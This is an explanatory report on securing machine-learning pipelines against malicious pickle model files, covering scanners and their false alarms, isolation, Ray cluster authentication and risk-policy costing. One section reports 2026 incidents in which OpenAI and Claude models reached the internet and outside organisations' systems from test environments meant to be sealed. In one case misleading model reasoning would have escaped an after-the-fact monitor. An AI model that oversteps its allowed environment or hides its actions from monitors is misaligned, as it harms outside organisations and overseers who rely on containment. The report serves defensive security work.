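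Fickling's false-alarm rate ranges from 1% to 100%, and much of the difference seems to come from which list of safe functions it uses. Trail of Bits, which makes Fickling, built a list for machine learning from 3,000 pickle files in popular repositories. Qin and colleagues describe a default list that permits only a few built-in Python functions, which almost no real model could satisfy. Trail of Bits' test was also easier in one respect, because the company created the malicious files by inserting attacks into clean ones.

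Fickling and ModelAudit did badly on eBay's benign files partly because Lan and colleagues counted warnings about them as false alarms. The files contained custom loading instructions that could have run code but were harmless as written, so a cautious company might want those warnings. Because every file in eBay's test was synthetic, the percentages don't predict how often a scanner will fail on real models. However, the eBay team made none of the scanners it tested, whereas PickleBall, Fickling and DITTO each did best in tests that their own makers designed.

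DITTO's benign files were real models. Earlier researchers had collected most of its 92 malicious files, and Qin and colleagues made nine. Missing none of the 92 is a strong result, but a scanner that missed 3% of attacks would still have about a 6% chance of catching them all if they were a random sample. They were not, and attackers can change their methods once a scanner is widely used.

DITTO's accuracy also depends heavily on its language model. It missed 24 of the 92 malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano in place of the default DeepSeek model, but made no errors with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. The default model produced 20 false alarms over three runs, and in seven of them its output described harmless behaviour and then labelled the file malicious. A company that adopted DITTO would need to repeat the tests whenever it changed the language model. It should also consider what the scanner sends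 out, since a remotely hosted model receives details of the company's files.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

A false-alarm rate that looks tolerable in a test can create a lot of work when nearly all files are harmless. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of 706 benign files, or 25.1%. Suppose the mail provider's researchers download 1,000 benign files and one malicious file in a year, and the scanner catches the malicious one. The provider would also get about 251 false alarms at PickleScan's rate, or seven at DITTO's rate of 0.7%.

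If b is the number of benign files, m the number of malicious ones, f the false-alarm rate and d the share of malicious files that the scanner catches, the chance that a flagged file is malicious is

P = dm / (dm + fb)

| | PickleScan at 25.1% | DITTO at 0.7% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms | 251 | 7 |
| Correct alarms | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that a flagged file is malicious | 0.4% | 12.5% |
| Time to review the false alarms, at ten minutes each | About 42 hours | 70 minutes |

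In DITTO's test set, about 93% of flagged files were malicious, because the set had one malicious file for every ten benign ones. With the same scanner, 12.5% of the provider's flagged files would be malicious, because attacks are rarer in its downloads.

The two false-alarm rates come from different test sets. PickleScan's 25.1% comes from 706 files that Hugging Face had not scanned or had labelled unsafe, so they may be harder than average. On DITTO's test set, PickleScan's rate was 28.7%, which would mean 287 false alarms. DITTO does much better than PickleScan on either figure, but Qin and colleagues built it and chose the test set.

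Ten minutes may also be too little for a proper review. To clear one flagged flair model, Kellas and colleagues had to read its instructions and check them against the library's source code. A reviewer who has dismissed 200 harmless alarms may not look carefully at the next one. The provider can save some of this work by recording the fingerprint of each approved file, so that nobody has to review the same file twice. It could also write rules for the libraries it uses most, but a rule that ignores a function everywhere would ignore it in malicious files too.

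### Files without a verdict

Missing verdicts also occur outside test sets. The 685 unscanned pickle files mentioned earlier were about 7% of the recent pickle files that Qin and colleagues identified on Hugging Face. They found nothing malicious in the unscanned files, but a researcher downloading one would not have known that.

The promotion gate should block any file without a verdict. In eBay's test, this rule would have mattered much more than the choice of scanner.

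| Policy | Malicious families admitted | Benign families refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ModelScan, admitting files without a verdict | 48 of 70 | 0 of 65 |
| ModelScan, refusing files without a verdict | 0 of 70 | 20 of 65 |
| ModelAudit, which reached a verdict on every family | 0 of 70 | 60 of 65 |

A careless script can easily end up with the first policy. If it blocks a file only when the scanner prints a warning, it will let the file through when the scanner crashes or times out. The gate should instead require a completed scan with an explicit result and refuse the file otherwise, including when the scanner doesn't support the format or its output can't be read.

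Adding a second scanner may help less than expected. Among the families on which ModelScan reached no verdict, ModelAudit flagged all 48 malicious ones but also all 20 benign ones. Using it as a backup would therefore have admitted and refused the same families as the simple refusal rule. Blocking any file that either scanner flags would have been worse, because the provider would have had all of ModelAudit's false alarms.

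When the gate refuses a file, the researcher can save the model in another format or ask someone to examine it on an isolated machine. The gate keeps the model out of production in the meantime. The provider will sometimes lose time on a good file, and researchers will complain if this happens often. The provider should count refusals, because a rising number may mean that the scanner no longer supports a format the team uses.

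### Rebuilding a file without its code

Email security products sometimes take a document apart and rebuild it without any parts that could run code, whether or not they detect an attack. *Zero-Trust Artificial Intelligence Model Security Based on Moving Target Defense* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2025) applies this method, called content disarm and reconstruction, to pickle models.

Their program loads the file with a restricted loader that checks each function call and its arguments. It skips forbidden calls and keeps whatever else it can load, whereas most restricted loaders stop at the first forbidden import. It then saves the result as a new pickle or a safetensors file. The program tries to keep hostile instructions from running at all, while the gate described in the previous section converts models by running the pickle normally in a disposable worker.

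Gilkarov and Dubin first tested the program on 129 ordinary PyTorch models, all of which loaded correctly. They then tested it on 61 malicious files that other researchers had collected from Hugging Face. The program blocked every attack, but only 19 of the files still loaded. Two conventional restricted loaders also blocked every attack, but loaded none of the files. One likely reason the program loaded so few is that attackers often put the hostile call where the instruction to build the model should be, so removing the call may leave no model to load.

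Even the 19 may not be useful. The paper reports that they loaded and that Fickling rated many of them less dangerous afterwards, but not whether they still did their original job. The researchers tested their own method, for which they had applied for a patent. They note that someone has to keep the rules on permitted calls up to date.

If a file contains an attack, the mail provider would do better to discard it than rebuild it, since whoever planted the code could also have altered the weights. Rebuilding makes more sense for the provider's own old files, which may hold harmless but unwanted objects that a restricted loader rejects. The provider would still have to compare outputs, as it does after a conversion, because rebuilding may have removed something the filter needs.

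### Loading in isolation

Isolation doesn't depend on recognising an attack, which is why the gate already loads pickles in an isolated worker. The provider can isolate a file in several ways, which differ mainly in how much the isolated program shares with the rest of the computer.

| Method | What stays separate | What hostile code could still attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Process with its own restricted account | Files and rights that the operating system denies to that account | The operating system and everything else on the computer |
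| Container | Also its view of the file system, other programs and the network | The operating system's core, which it shares with other containers |
| Virtual machine | Also its own copy of the operating system | The software that runs the virtual machine, and any folders or devices it shares |

A virtual machine usually gives the strongest separation of the three, but it uses more memory and starts more slowly. The security researchers quoted above took similar precautions. Qin and colleagues loaded unscanned PyTorch files inside an isolated container, and Gilkarov and Dubin used a virtual machine and an account with few permissions. These are examples of good practice, but neither paper tested whether the isolation would hold against code written to break out of it.

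The scanner should also run in isolation, because some analysis tools load a file and watch what it does, which can set off an attack. Qin and colleagues left one such tool, ModelTracer, out of their tests because they considered it unsafe to run on an ordinary computer.

The provider could keep the old spam filter running in a virtual machine as a small service. A program outside sends in the text of a message, and the filter returns a score between 0 and 1. The outside program should accept only a number in that range, never a pickle, because opening one would let hostile code run outside the virtual machine. If the filter doesn't answer within a set time, the program should treat it as failed and use a backup rule. Like the gate's worker, the virtual machine should hold nothing worth stealing. Because it keeps running, it also needs limits on memory and processor time, and regular restarts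 from a clean copy so that any changes hostile code makes don't last.

The virtual machine only keeps a hostile filter from changing mailboxes directly or using the provider's other systems. The filter still reads every message it scores, and it could pass an attacker's spam or block genuine mail. The provider therefore has to monitor the filter's decisions as it would any other model's.

Isolation is still necessary after a clean scan. ModelScan missed 9 of the 84 malicious files (10.7%) in PickleBall's test set. At that rate, if one malicious file a year reaches the provider, there is about an 11% chance that the scanner will pass it. If hostile code then has a 5% chance of escaping the virtual machine, a figure invented for this example, the chance of both failures is 0.107 × 0.05, or about 0.5% a year, provided they are independent. A scanner that looks for dangerous functions may also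 miss a file that exploits a memory bug in the loading library, like the one PyTorch fixed in version 2.10.0.

The provider can use all three controls on the old filter. It would scan the file and, only if the scan returns a clean verdict, load it inside the virtual machine with a restricted loader. If the loader rejects a function that the filter needs, an engineer can review the function and add it to the loader's list of allowed functions for this file only. A mistake in the review would then expose the virtual machine, but it would not expose the rest of production unless the code escaped.

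## Network isolation around research tools and test runs

Putting the old spam filter in a virtual machine contains the damage from one file that the mail provider already knows is risky. But researchers also open many other files, install libraries written by strangers and run half-finished code, using tools connected to each other over a network. Hostile code on one research machine can use the same connections as the researcher. How far it gets depends on which tools require a login and what traffic can enter or leave the research network.

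### Tools that trust their network

Four open-source programs illustrate the problem.

| Tool | What researchers use it for | What an intruder could do if it had no login |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jupyter | Notebooks, which are web pages for writing code and running it piece by piece | Run commands with the notebook owner's rights |
| MLflow | Recording the settings, scores and model files from each experiment | Read past results or replace a stored model |
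| TensorBoard | Charts of a training run's progress | See what the team is working on |
| Ray | Dividing a large job among the computers in a cluster | Run code across the whole cluster |

A researcher often starts such a tool on one computer, where a login seems pointless because nobody else can connect. If the team later moves the tool to a shared server, adding logins means creating accounts, resetting passwords and fixing scripts that were written to connect without a login. It is easier to let only staff onto the network and trust everyone on it. NVIDIA's red team suggests that security in research is also weak because researchers value quick experiments and don't think of themselves as targets, since they usually aren't running a live service.

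A closed network can keep outsiders out, but it doesn't protect the tools from code that starts inside. If a researcher at the mail provider loads a malicious pickle file, its code runs on a trusted machine inside the network. That code could send a job to a Ray cluster that has no login, even if outsiders can't connect to the cluster directly.

Whether a copy of a tool requires a login depends on its version, its settings and any other program that controls access to it. Defaults also change, as Ray's did in 2026. The provider should therefore try to open each tool from a second machine without credentials, and repeat the test after every upgrade.

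### The dispute over Ray

In November 2023, Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, disclosed five vulnerabilities in it. According to TechTarget, Anyscale fixed four of them in version 2.8.1 but called the fifth a feature that needed no fix. The fifth allowed anyone who could reach Ray's job submission interface over the network to run code on the cluster without logging in.

NIST's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, the US government's public record of a flaw in Ray, marks the flaw as disputed. It gives Anyscale's position that Ray, as its documentation already stated, "is not intended for use outside of a strictly controlled network environment".

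Anyscale was partly right, because Ray would be useless if it couldn't run whatever code its users send. But a cluster could still check that users are authorised before running their code.

Months after the disclosure, researchers at the security company Oligo reported that attackers were exploiting the flaw widely and had compromised thousands of servers. The researchers named it ShadowRay. Anyscale replied that it had received no reports of exploitation. Both statements could be true, because companies that hadn't noticed an intrusion wouldn't have reported one.

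eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay Vulnerability* treats the dispute as a lesson in hidden assumptions. Ray's developers expected operators to close the network, and some operators evidently did not. The abuse seems to have continued. PT Security's *Anyscale · Anyscale Ray · CVE-2023-48022*, an entry in a vulnerability database, describes later campaigns that took over AI clusters and built a botnet, a group of hijacked computers, that spread by itself. It gives a figure of more than 230,000 exposed Ray servers. An exposed server is one that outsiders can reach, so this is not a count of break-ins.

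Relying on the network alone becomes riskier as a team runs more clusters. Suppose the mail provider has 20 clusters, and each has a 2% chance per year of being accidentally opened to the internet. If these mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Now suppose each cluster also requires a secret, and an outsider who finds an open cluster has a 10% chance of holding it. The yearly risk per cluster falls to 0.2%, and the chance that an outsider gets into at least one falls to 1 − 0.998²⁰, or about 4%. The percentages are invented, but they show why requiring a secret is useful even on a network that is supposed to be closed.

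### What Ray's tokens protect

Ray added such a secret, called a token, in version 2.52. Every computer in the cluster and every program that connects to it must present the same token. The feature was optional at first, and in May 2026 Ray's *Token Authentication* still described authentication as off by default. Ray's later documentation describes a gradual change.

| Ray version | Cluster that a script starts on its own computer | Cluster of several computers |
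| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2.52 | No token authentication | No token authentication |
| 2.52 to 2.58 | Optional | Optional |
| 2.59 and 2.60 | On by default | Optional |
| 2.61 onwards | On by default | On by default |

The head node is the computer that coordinates a Ray cluster. In version 2.59, if an engineer starts one by hand without a token, the cluster runs without authentication and logs a warning that is easy to miss. From version 2.61, the head node will not start unless it has a token or someone has deliberately turned authentication off. If two computers have different settings, the connection fails, and Ray never falls back to running without a token. These failures may annoy the engineer who has to fix them, but they prevent a forgotten setting from leaving the cluster open.

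Clusters that use tokens still depend on network isolation for much of their security. Ray's documentation warns that tokens travel unencrypted over HTTP, so anyone who can read the traffic can copy them. It tells users not to expose clusters to the internet without encryption. Tokens also don't expire, and a cluster keeps the same token for as long as it runs. If a researcher leaves the mail provider, the team has to restart the cluster with a new token and give it to everyone who remains. Anyscale also exempts some communication between programs on the same computer from token checks because it considers that context trusted.

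For a team that uses pickle, the greatest weakness is that Ray stores the token by default in a plain text file in the researcher's home folder. File permissions can stop colleagues from reading it, but a malicious pickle runs with the researcher's own rights, so it can read the token and submit jobs as the researcher. The provider should therefore have researchers load unfamiliar pickles under an account that has no token. Privilege tiering also applies, so a production cluster needs a token that isn't stored on any research machine.

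### Passwords and pickles in Kaggle code

Researchers also put secrets directly into their code. In 2023, NVIDIA's red team measured this and other risky habits on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. The team analysed about 3.5 million Python files and notebooks that users had run there between April 2020 and August 2023.

NVIDIA used one program to find credentials and check whether they still worked, and another that applied 162 rules to find risky coding patterns. The first found over 140 different live credentials for services such as OpenAI, Amazon's cloud and the code-hosting site GitHub. NVIDIA reported the credentials to Kaggle in August 2023, and Kaggle took steps to reduce the risk.

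Isolating a research machine does not protect a password written into a notebook that is later published. Kaggle runs its users' code in temporary environments, separate from their own computers, but anyone who reads a published notebook can copy a password from it and use it elsewhere. NVIDIA recommends giving researchers short-lived credentials and scanning code for secrets before it leaves their machines.

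The files imported Python's pickle module almost 5,000 times, but imported ONNX directly only nine times. The pickle count understates its use, because other libraries also load pickle files. NVIDIA found over 45,000 places where code did this through the common data libraries pandas, joblib or NumPy. Some notebooks loaded every file in a folder with pickle allowed, so the code in a single malicious file would have run.

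The ratio of more than 500 to one probably exaggerates the gap between the formats. A researcher can export a model to ONNX through PyTorch without importing ONNX's own library, and Kaggle competitors seldom need to move a model into other software. Many of the 3.5 million files are also saved versions of the same projects.

NVIDIA warned that all the code came from one competition site, which rewards speed and accuracy and usually supplies the data. The tools found only the kinds of credential and coding error they were set up to recognise, and the team thought attackers could exploit only some of the findings. But NVIDIA also found passwords and similar problems in more than 300 highly ranked machine-learning projects on GitHub, which suggests that these habits also occur outside competitions.

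The results describe what researchers did in the early 2020s, mostly before the release of safetensors. The newer counts by Kellas and colleagues and by Qin and colleagues cover published model files, so they don't show how researchers write code today or how often they leave passwords in it.

NVIDIA also found misspelt library names, such as "panda" for pandas and "mathplotlib" for matplotlib. Attackers sometimes publish malicious packages under such names. Installing a Python package can run its author's code, so a typo could let an attacker into the research network. The team therefore suggested that organisations consider keeping internal collections of approved libraries and datasets, while accepting that this might slow research.

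### Three levels of isolation

The mail provider has three main ways to limit a research network's connection to the internet. It can disconnect the network completely, add an internal mirror that holds copies of approved packages, or allow filtered access to selected sites.

| Arrangement | Work it permits | Work it prevents or delays | Services that become part of the boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
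| Fully disconnected | Training and testing with data and libraries already inside | Anything that needs a new library, dataset or web page | The machine that transfers files in and out |
| Internal mirror | The same, plus installing any approved package at once | Trying unapproved packages and using live websites | The mirror, the program that fills it and the people who approve packages |
| Filtered internet access | Most ordinary research, including public downloads and some live pages | Using sites that are not on the permitted list | The filter, its list and every permitted site that accepts uploads |

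Rapid7, a security company, makes a related point about AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running programs and using other tools. When package mirrors, build systems, internal file stores and the software that runs the tests stand between an agent and the internet, they become part of the security boundary. The same is true for hostile code in a pickle file, because if the code can take over a mirror that has internet access, the research network is no longer isolated.

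In a fully disconnected environment, a malicious pickle can't send customers' mail to its author or receive new instructions. It can still delete experiments, alter the model being trained or hide data in the results that a researcher takes out. The transfer machine therefore has to check outgoing files as well as incoming ones. UK Biobank's experience showed that a lot of data can leave labelled as results.

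Supporting services are easy to overlook because they aren't part of the research itself. In 2026, OpenAI reduced internet connections from its training and test environments but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company then had AI agents search these services for vulnerabilities, and the agents found some in almost every one. OpenAI has since applied patches and tightened network restrictions. At the mail provider, a logging server that collects messages from the research network and forwards them to an outside supplier would deserve the same scrutiny.

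A mirror can work in two ways, and the difference affects security. An on-demand mirror fetches any package a researcher requests and saves a copy. It records what entered the network, but it will fetch a malicious package with a misspelt name just as readily as a good one. A curated mirror offers only packages that someone has approved, so the same mistake produces an error message. To add a package to a curated mirror, an engineer could follow four steps:

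1. Fetch one exact version on a separate machine that holds no research data.
2. Check the package and everything else it installs.
3. Record a fingerprint of each file and copy the files to the mirror.
4. Let research machines read from the mirror, but not write to it.

Models can go through the same mirror if they first pass checks like those at the promotion gate. A malicious pickle is still unsafe after it is copied to an internal server, and researchers may trust it more there.

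Filtered access suits work that needs current information. A researcher studying a new fraud may want to see the web page that a message links to, and a copy saved last month won't include a page posted this morning. But a site used for downloads may also accept uploads. If the filter permits a code-hosting site, hostile code could send stolen mail to an attacker's account there, and the filter would allow it. The provider could instead fetch suspicious pages on a separate machine with no customer data and pass only a picture of each page to the researcher.

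OpenAI has tried to give its most advanced models some of the benefits of web access without connecting them to the internet. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), the company built a large, indexed collection of stored web content that models can use during training. OpenAI maintains that this removes the risk of a model affecting outside systems. The copies can't show how a live site would respond or what has changed since they were saved, but that matters less for training than for investigating a fraud that happened the same day.

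### Test environments that were still connected

Several incidents in 2026 showed that engineers can be wrong about whether an environment is isolated. In July, OpenAI models reached the internet from an environment that was meant to be sealed and gained access to Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic found that some of its Claude models had reached other organisations' systems from a partner's test environment that both companies had believed was offline. In September, an OpenAI model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access.

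Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 past test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. None of the organisations Anthropic reached had noticed anything.

Even a rate that low can matter to a company that tests on a large scale. If every run had an independent chance of one in 23,500, a programme of 10,000 runs would have about a 35% chance of at least one such event. The real runs weren't independent, since four of the six repeated the same test and affected the same organisation. Counting those four as one incident would lower the chance to about 19%. Neither figure predicts what would happen elsewhere, because the risk depends on which tests a company runs and how they are set up.

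In September, Anthropic reported that its first search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this search flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Anthropic carried out these searches itself, but has also agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, wide access for its own investigation.

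### What the companies changed

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for a manual review when it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) at the end of August. In that post, Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment.

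Under the new rules, a cybersecurity test should have no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the service that runs the model, and the keys for that service stay outside the test environment. Someone must verify this before each evaluation. A monitor watches the run and stops it if the model goes beyond the permitted targets. Separately, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, an effort that had begun in April.

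In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases in which Claude took actions on real websites that it should not have. The company considered them much less serious than the earlier incidents. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it could show that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable. It also moved some public tests offline and stopped running others.

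OpenAI made similar changes after the July incident, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026). The company paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which workloads could resume. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for release.

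OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced the number of accounts with permanent access. It designed the new network controls so that an attacker who compromised one workload or supporting service still could not reach the internet. The company also expanded its monitoring, and estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Staff are expected to pause an activity if it triggers an alert about a critical boundary and they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

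After the September incident, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes offline environments for training and testing. It notes that models in development may not have completed their safety training, so they need different protection from the models customers use. Business Standard reports that OpenAI resumed training with internet access blocked and intends to keep it blocked until it has adequate safeguards.

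### Disconnection or better controls

These decisions favour disconnected testing, at least for now, but some people who know the work well doubt it is practical. InfoCom reports that an OpenAI security engineer often received demands on social media to simply unplug the models. The engineer explained that training uses many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build, alter and test the environments. The engineer thought the demands showed how little the public understood about how the laboratories work.

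Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that separating AI data centres from the internet would in effect require companies to move research teams into those buildings, in Iowa or elsewhere. He also questioned whether the security benefit would justify the burden for a company that did this alone.

Adler's objection applies most strongly to disconnecting a whole data centre. OpenAI's announcement concerns the environments where models train, and a company can cut those off from the internet while its staff keep working remotely, without moving near the data centre. The staff connection needs its own checks.

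In July, Anthropic was more hopeful about controls, expressing "cautious optimism" that tighter monitoring and controls around test infrastructure, and further work on how models behave, could overcome this type of risk. It also argued that the field should weigh the danger of giving tests internet access against the realism that access adds. A model that will browse the web for customers may behave differently in a test where it can read only stored pages.

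Anthropic later tested how well monitoring would have worked. It reports that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. A separate set of monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed one of the three main incidents because the reasoning was misleading. The live monitors' results are encouraging, but Anthropic built these monitors after the incidents and tested them on the same kind of behaviour, so they may do less well on something new.

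The September incident at OpenAI raises problems for both positions. It happened after the company tightened its controls in August, which suggests that better controls can still fail. But the environment was already supposed to have no internet access, so requiring disconnection didn't ensure it. Monitoring can reveal that a supposedly disconnected environment still has a route out, and disconnection limits the harm when monitoring misses something. Neither company has published a comparison of the two approaches on the same work, so it isn't clear how much safety each adds.

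The mail provider's risk is different because a malicious pickle does not search for new ways to finish a task, as an AI model might, and the incidents can't be used to estimate how often pickles escape. The provider could test unfamiliar files in a disconnected environment, give researchers a curated mirror for daily work and keep filtered web access on separate machines. Before each test of an unfamiliar file, a harmless program inside the disconnected environment should try to contact the provider's own internet server through every service the environment can reach. The test should start only if all those attempts fail.

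## Choosing between removing a component and containing it

If its researchers stopped using pickle, the mail provider would no longer have to scan pickles, convert them at the gate or keep the old spam filter in a virtual machine. It would still need separate networks and accounts, because a malicious software package can do as much harm as a malicious model. Researchers would also have to rework every script and model that depends on the format, and that work could cost the provider more than the attacks it prevents.

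### Ways to respond to a risk

NIST's *Managing Information Security Risk* (SP 800-39) lists five ways an organisation can respond to a risk: accept, avoid, mitigate, share or transfer it. Sharing passes part of the responsibility to another organisation, and transferring passes all of it.

| Response | When NIST considers it appropriate | What the mail provider might do about pickle |
| --- | --- | --- |
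| Accept | The risk is within the organisation's tolerance | Let researchers load pickles on machines that hold only public data |
| Avoid | The risk exceeds that tolerance | Stop using pickle |
| Mitigate | The organisation can't accept, avoid, share or transfer some of the risk | Scan pickles and load them in isolation |
| Share or transfer | The organisation wants to shift liability and has the means to do so | Buy insurance against a data breach |

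Insurance does little to protect against a malicious pickle file. NIST points out that transferring a risk makes the harm neither less likely nor less severe. An insurer might pay the provider after a leak, but strangers would still have the customers' mail.

The guide defines avoidance broadly, as either getting rid of a technology or changing how or where the organisation uses it. By this definition, NVIDIA's rule avoids the risk in production even though researchers keep using pickle. The guide says in a footnote that the categories overlap and that avoidance can be thought of as "mitigating risk to zero".

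An organisation can also change its response over time. In NIST's example, an organisation accepts an unfiltered outside connection for a short time during an emergency, then cuts it, searches for malware that may have entered, and later installs better controls. The mail provider could similarly accept the risk from its old filter for a month while engineers build the virtual machine, then rely on the virtual machine until they replace the filter.

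NIST partly supports both sides of the argument over pickle. It suggests that avoidance may be the key to an adequate response, because organisations can't fully trust the technology they can afford, and warns that mitigation can quickly stop being cost-effective. But it also compares three ways to protect laptops that employees take abroad: lending them clean machines, removing the hard drives, or inspecting the laptops before they reconnect to the network. Inspection is the least effective of the three, but NIST considers it the best for the organisation's work because travellers keep their usual programs and data.

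### When another control is good enough

Payment-card companies have detailed rules on when a business may use a different control from the required one. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, calls the alternative a compensating control. It must:

- meet the intent and rigour of the original requirement
- provide a similar level of defence
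- go "above and beyond" the standard's other requirements
- deal with any extra risk that comes from not meeting the original requirement
- work now and in the future, since it can't make up for a task that someone missed in the past.

The standard illustrates "above and beyond" with administrators' passwords. A company that can't encrypt them in transit can't offer longer passwords as compensation, because the standard already requires complex passwords and they don't prevent interception. By contrast, a company waiting for a security update could compensate by combining network segmentation, a short list of permitted devices and monitoring of all traffic to the vulnerable machine.

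The mail provider could apply the same tests to exceptions to its pickle ban. If every research machine must already have a login and up-to-date software, those measures can't justify an exception. An isolated virtual machine might, because the provider doesn't require one for ordinary models.

Only a company with a legitimate, documented technical or business constraint may use a compensating control. The PCI Security Standards Council said in a slide presentation that business convenience "is not a 'constraint'" and that poor planning is not a valid reason. A researcher who saves models as pickles out of habit would therefore not qualify, but the old spam filter might, because rewriting its code could break it.

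It is less clear that the virtual machine provides a similar level of defence, because it only limits what hostile code can reach, whereas a ban keeps the code from running at all. A strict assessor might therefore refuse the exception.

In June 2026 the council published further guidance, which it describes in *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*. Compensating controls are for companies that cannot meet a requirement as written. A company that could meet the requirement but prefers another method must use the customized approach, which suits companies that can design, test and maintain their own controls. Under either option, an assessor who helped design a control may not assess it.

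If a provider's policy bans pickle everywhere, a general permission for researchers to use it can't count as a compensating control, because most researchers could switch formats. The provider would have to either approve exceptions one at a time or write a policy that allows pickle in development from the start.

### A procedure for deciding

The provider can combine NIST's responses and the PCI DSS tests in a seven-step procedure. The table applies the procedure to the old spam filter, using invented figures.

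| Step | Answer for the old filter |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Name the harm | Code in the filter's file copies customers' mail out of production |
| 2. Ask whether a substitute exists | Safetensors can hold the weights, but someone must rewrite the code that counts words |
| 3. Price the substitute | $60,000 to rewrite and test the filter |
| 4. List controls that fail independently | A restricted loader, and a virtual machine with no outbound connections |
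| 5. Estimate the residual risk | A 0.075% chance per year of a $20 million loss, or $15,000 a year |
| 6. Name an owner | The head of the mail service |
| 7. Set an expiry date | Twelve months from approval, or sooner if someone finds a serious flaw in the controls |

The harm in step 1 should be specific. Nobody can estimate a loss from "Pickle is insecure", but the cost of a mail leak depends on facts the provider can look up, such as how many mailboxes the filter reads. The price in step 3 should cover the initial work, training and maintenance for as long as the provider will use the substitute.

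Step 4 is easy to get wrong because two controls that look different may have the same weakness. Trail of Bits uploaded a malicious pickle to a test repository on Hugging Face, and the site's scanners did not flag it. Trail of Bits blamed the scanners' reliance on lists of known dangerous functions, which can never cover every Python library. If two scanners each miss 10% of malicious files, both will miss only 1% when their failures are independent, but the second adds nothing when they use similar lists and miss the same files. A virtual machine doesn't depend on such a list, so it is a better second control.

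The estimate in step 5 should allow for people becoming less careful once a safeguard is in place. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* describes a survey that asked practitioners how comfortable they felt running four scripts that load a shared model, two in Keras and two in PyTorch. The researchers did not tell participants that the study was about security. Average comfort was higher when a script used a security setting, rising from 5.9 to 7.0 in one comparison and by more in the other. The survey did not measure behaviour, but the effect could matter. If a scanner halves the risk from each file and people then feel safe enough to load twice as many unfamiliar files, the total risk stays about the same.

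The owner in step 6 should be able to pay for a replacement or switch the filter off. The researcher who wants the exception usually can't do either. NVIDIA's red team says that, ideally, a system should miss company standards only because management has filed and approved an exception.

### The cost of three pickle policies

The same reasoning can help the provider choose a general policy. For each policy, the expected yearly cost is

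T = C + W + Σ pᵢLᵢ

where C is the cost of the controls, W is the value of the work that researchers lose, pᵢ is the yearly probability of an incident in environment i, and Lᵢ is the loss from that incident. The last term adds the expected losses for all the environments.

Suppose the provider can ban pickle everywhere, ban it only outside development, or allow it everywhere with scanning. In this invented example, an incident costs $1 million in development and $20 million in production.

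| | Ban everywhere | Ban outside development | Allow everywhere with scanning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controls | $100,000 | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| Lost work | $300,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected development loss | $0 | 5% × $1 million = $50,000 | 5% × $1 million = $50,000 |
| Expected production loss | 0.1% × $20 million = $20,000 | 0.3% × $20 million = $60,000 | 2% × $20 million = $400,000 |
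| Total | $420,000 | $230,000 | $490,000 |

The partial ban is the cheapest option when expected loss is included. Moving to it from scanning costs an extra $80,000 in controls and lost work but reduces the expected loss by $340,000. Moving from a partial ban to a total ban costs another $280,000 and reduces the expected loss by only $90,000.

This result depends on how much an attacker could damage or steal in development. If L is the loss from a development incident, the partial ban costs $180,000 + 0.05L and the total ban costs $420,000. The total ban is cheaper when L is above $4.8 million. A company that keeps weights worth $10 million on its research machines would expect to pay $680,000 a year under the partial ban.

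The mail provider's loss from an incident, L, could exceed $4.8 million even if it has no valuable weights. If researchers can read customers' mail from machines that load pickle files, an incident in development may be as costly as one in production. Moving the mail and any valuable weights to other machines would lower L, and might cost much less than changing every researcher's tools.

### How uncertain estimates change the ranking

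Few companies could defend a probability such as 0.3%, and modest changes in the estimates can make any of the three policies the cheapest.

| Change to the example | Ban everywhere | Ban outside development | Allow with scanning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $420,000 | $230,000 | $490,000 |
| Partial ban leaves a 1.5% chance of a production incident, not 0.3% | $420,000 | $470,000 | $490,000 |
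| Scanning leaves a 0.5% chance of a production incident, not 2% | $420,000 | $230,000 | $190,000 |
| Total ban costs $150,000 in controls and lost work, not $400,000 | $170,000 | $230,000 | $490,000 |

The total ban becomes cheaper than the partial one if the partial ban leaves more than a 1.25% chance of a production incident, or if the total ban's controls and lost work cost less than $210,000. Scanning becomes the cheapest policy if it leaves less than a 0.7% chance of a production incident.

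The provider can't resolve such small differences from its own history. A company with a 0.3% chance of an incident per year has about a 97% chance of going ten years without one, and at 1.25% per year the chance is still about 88%. Ten years without an incident are therefore likely under either estimate, even though the two estimates support different policies.

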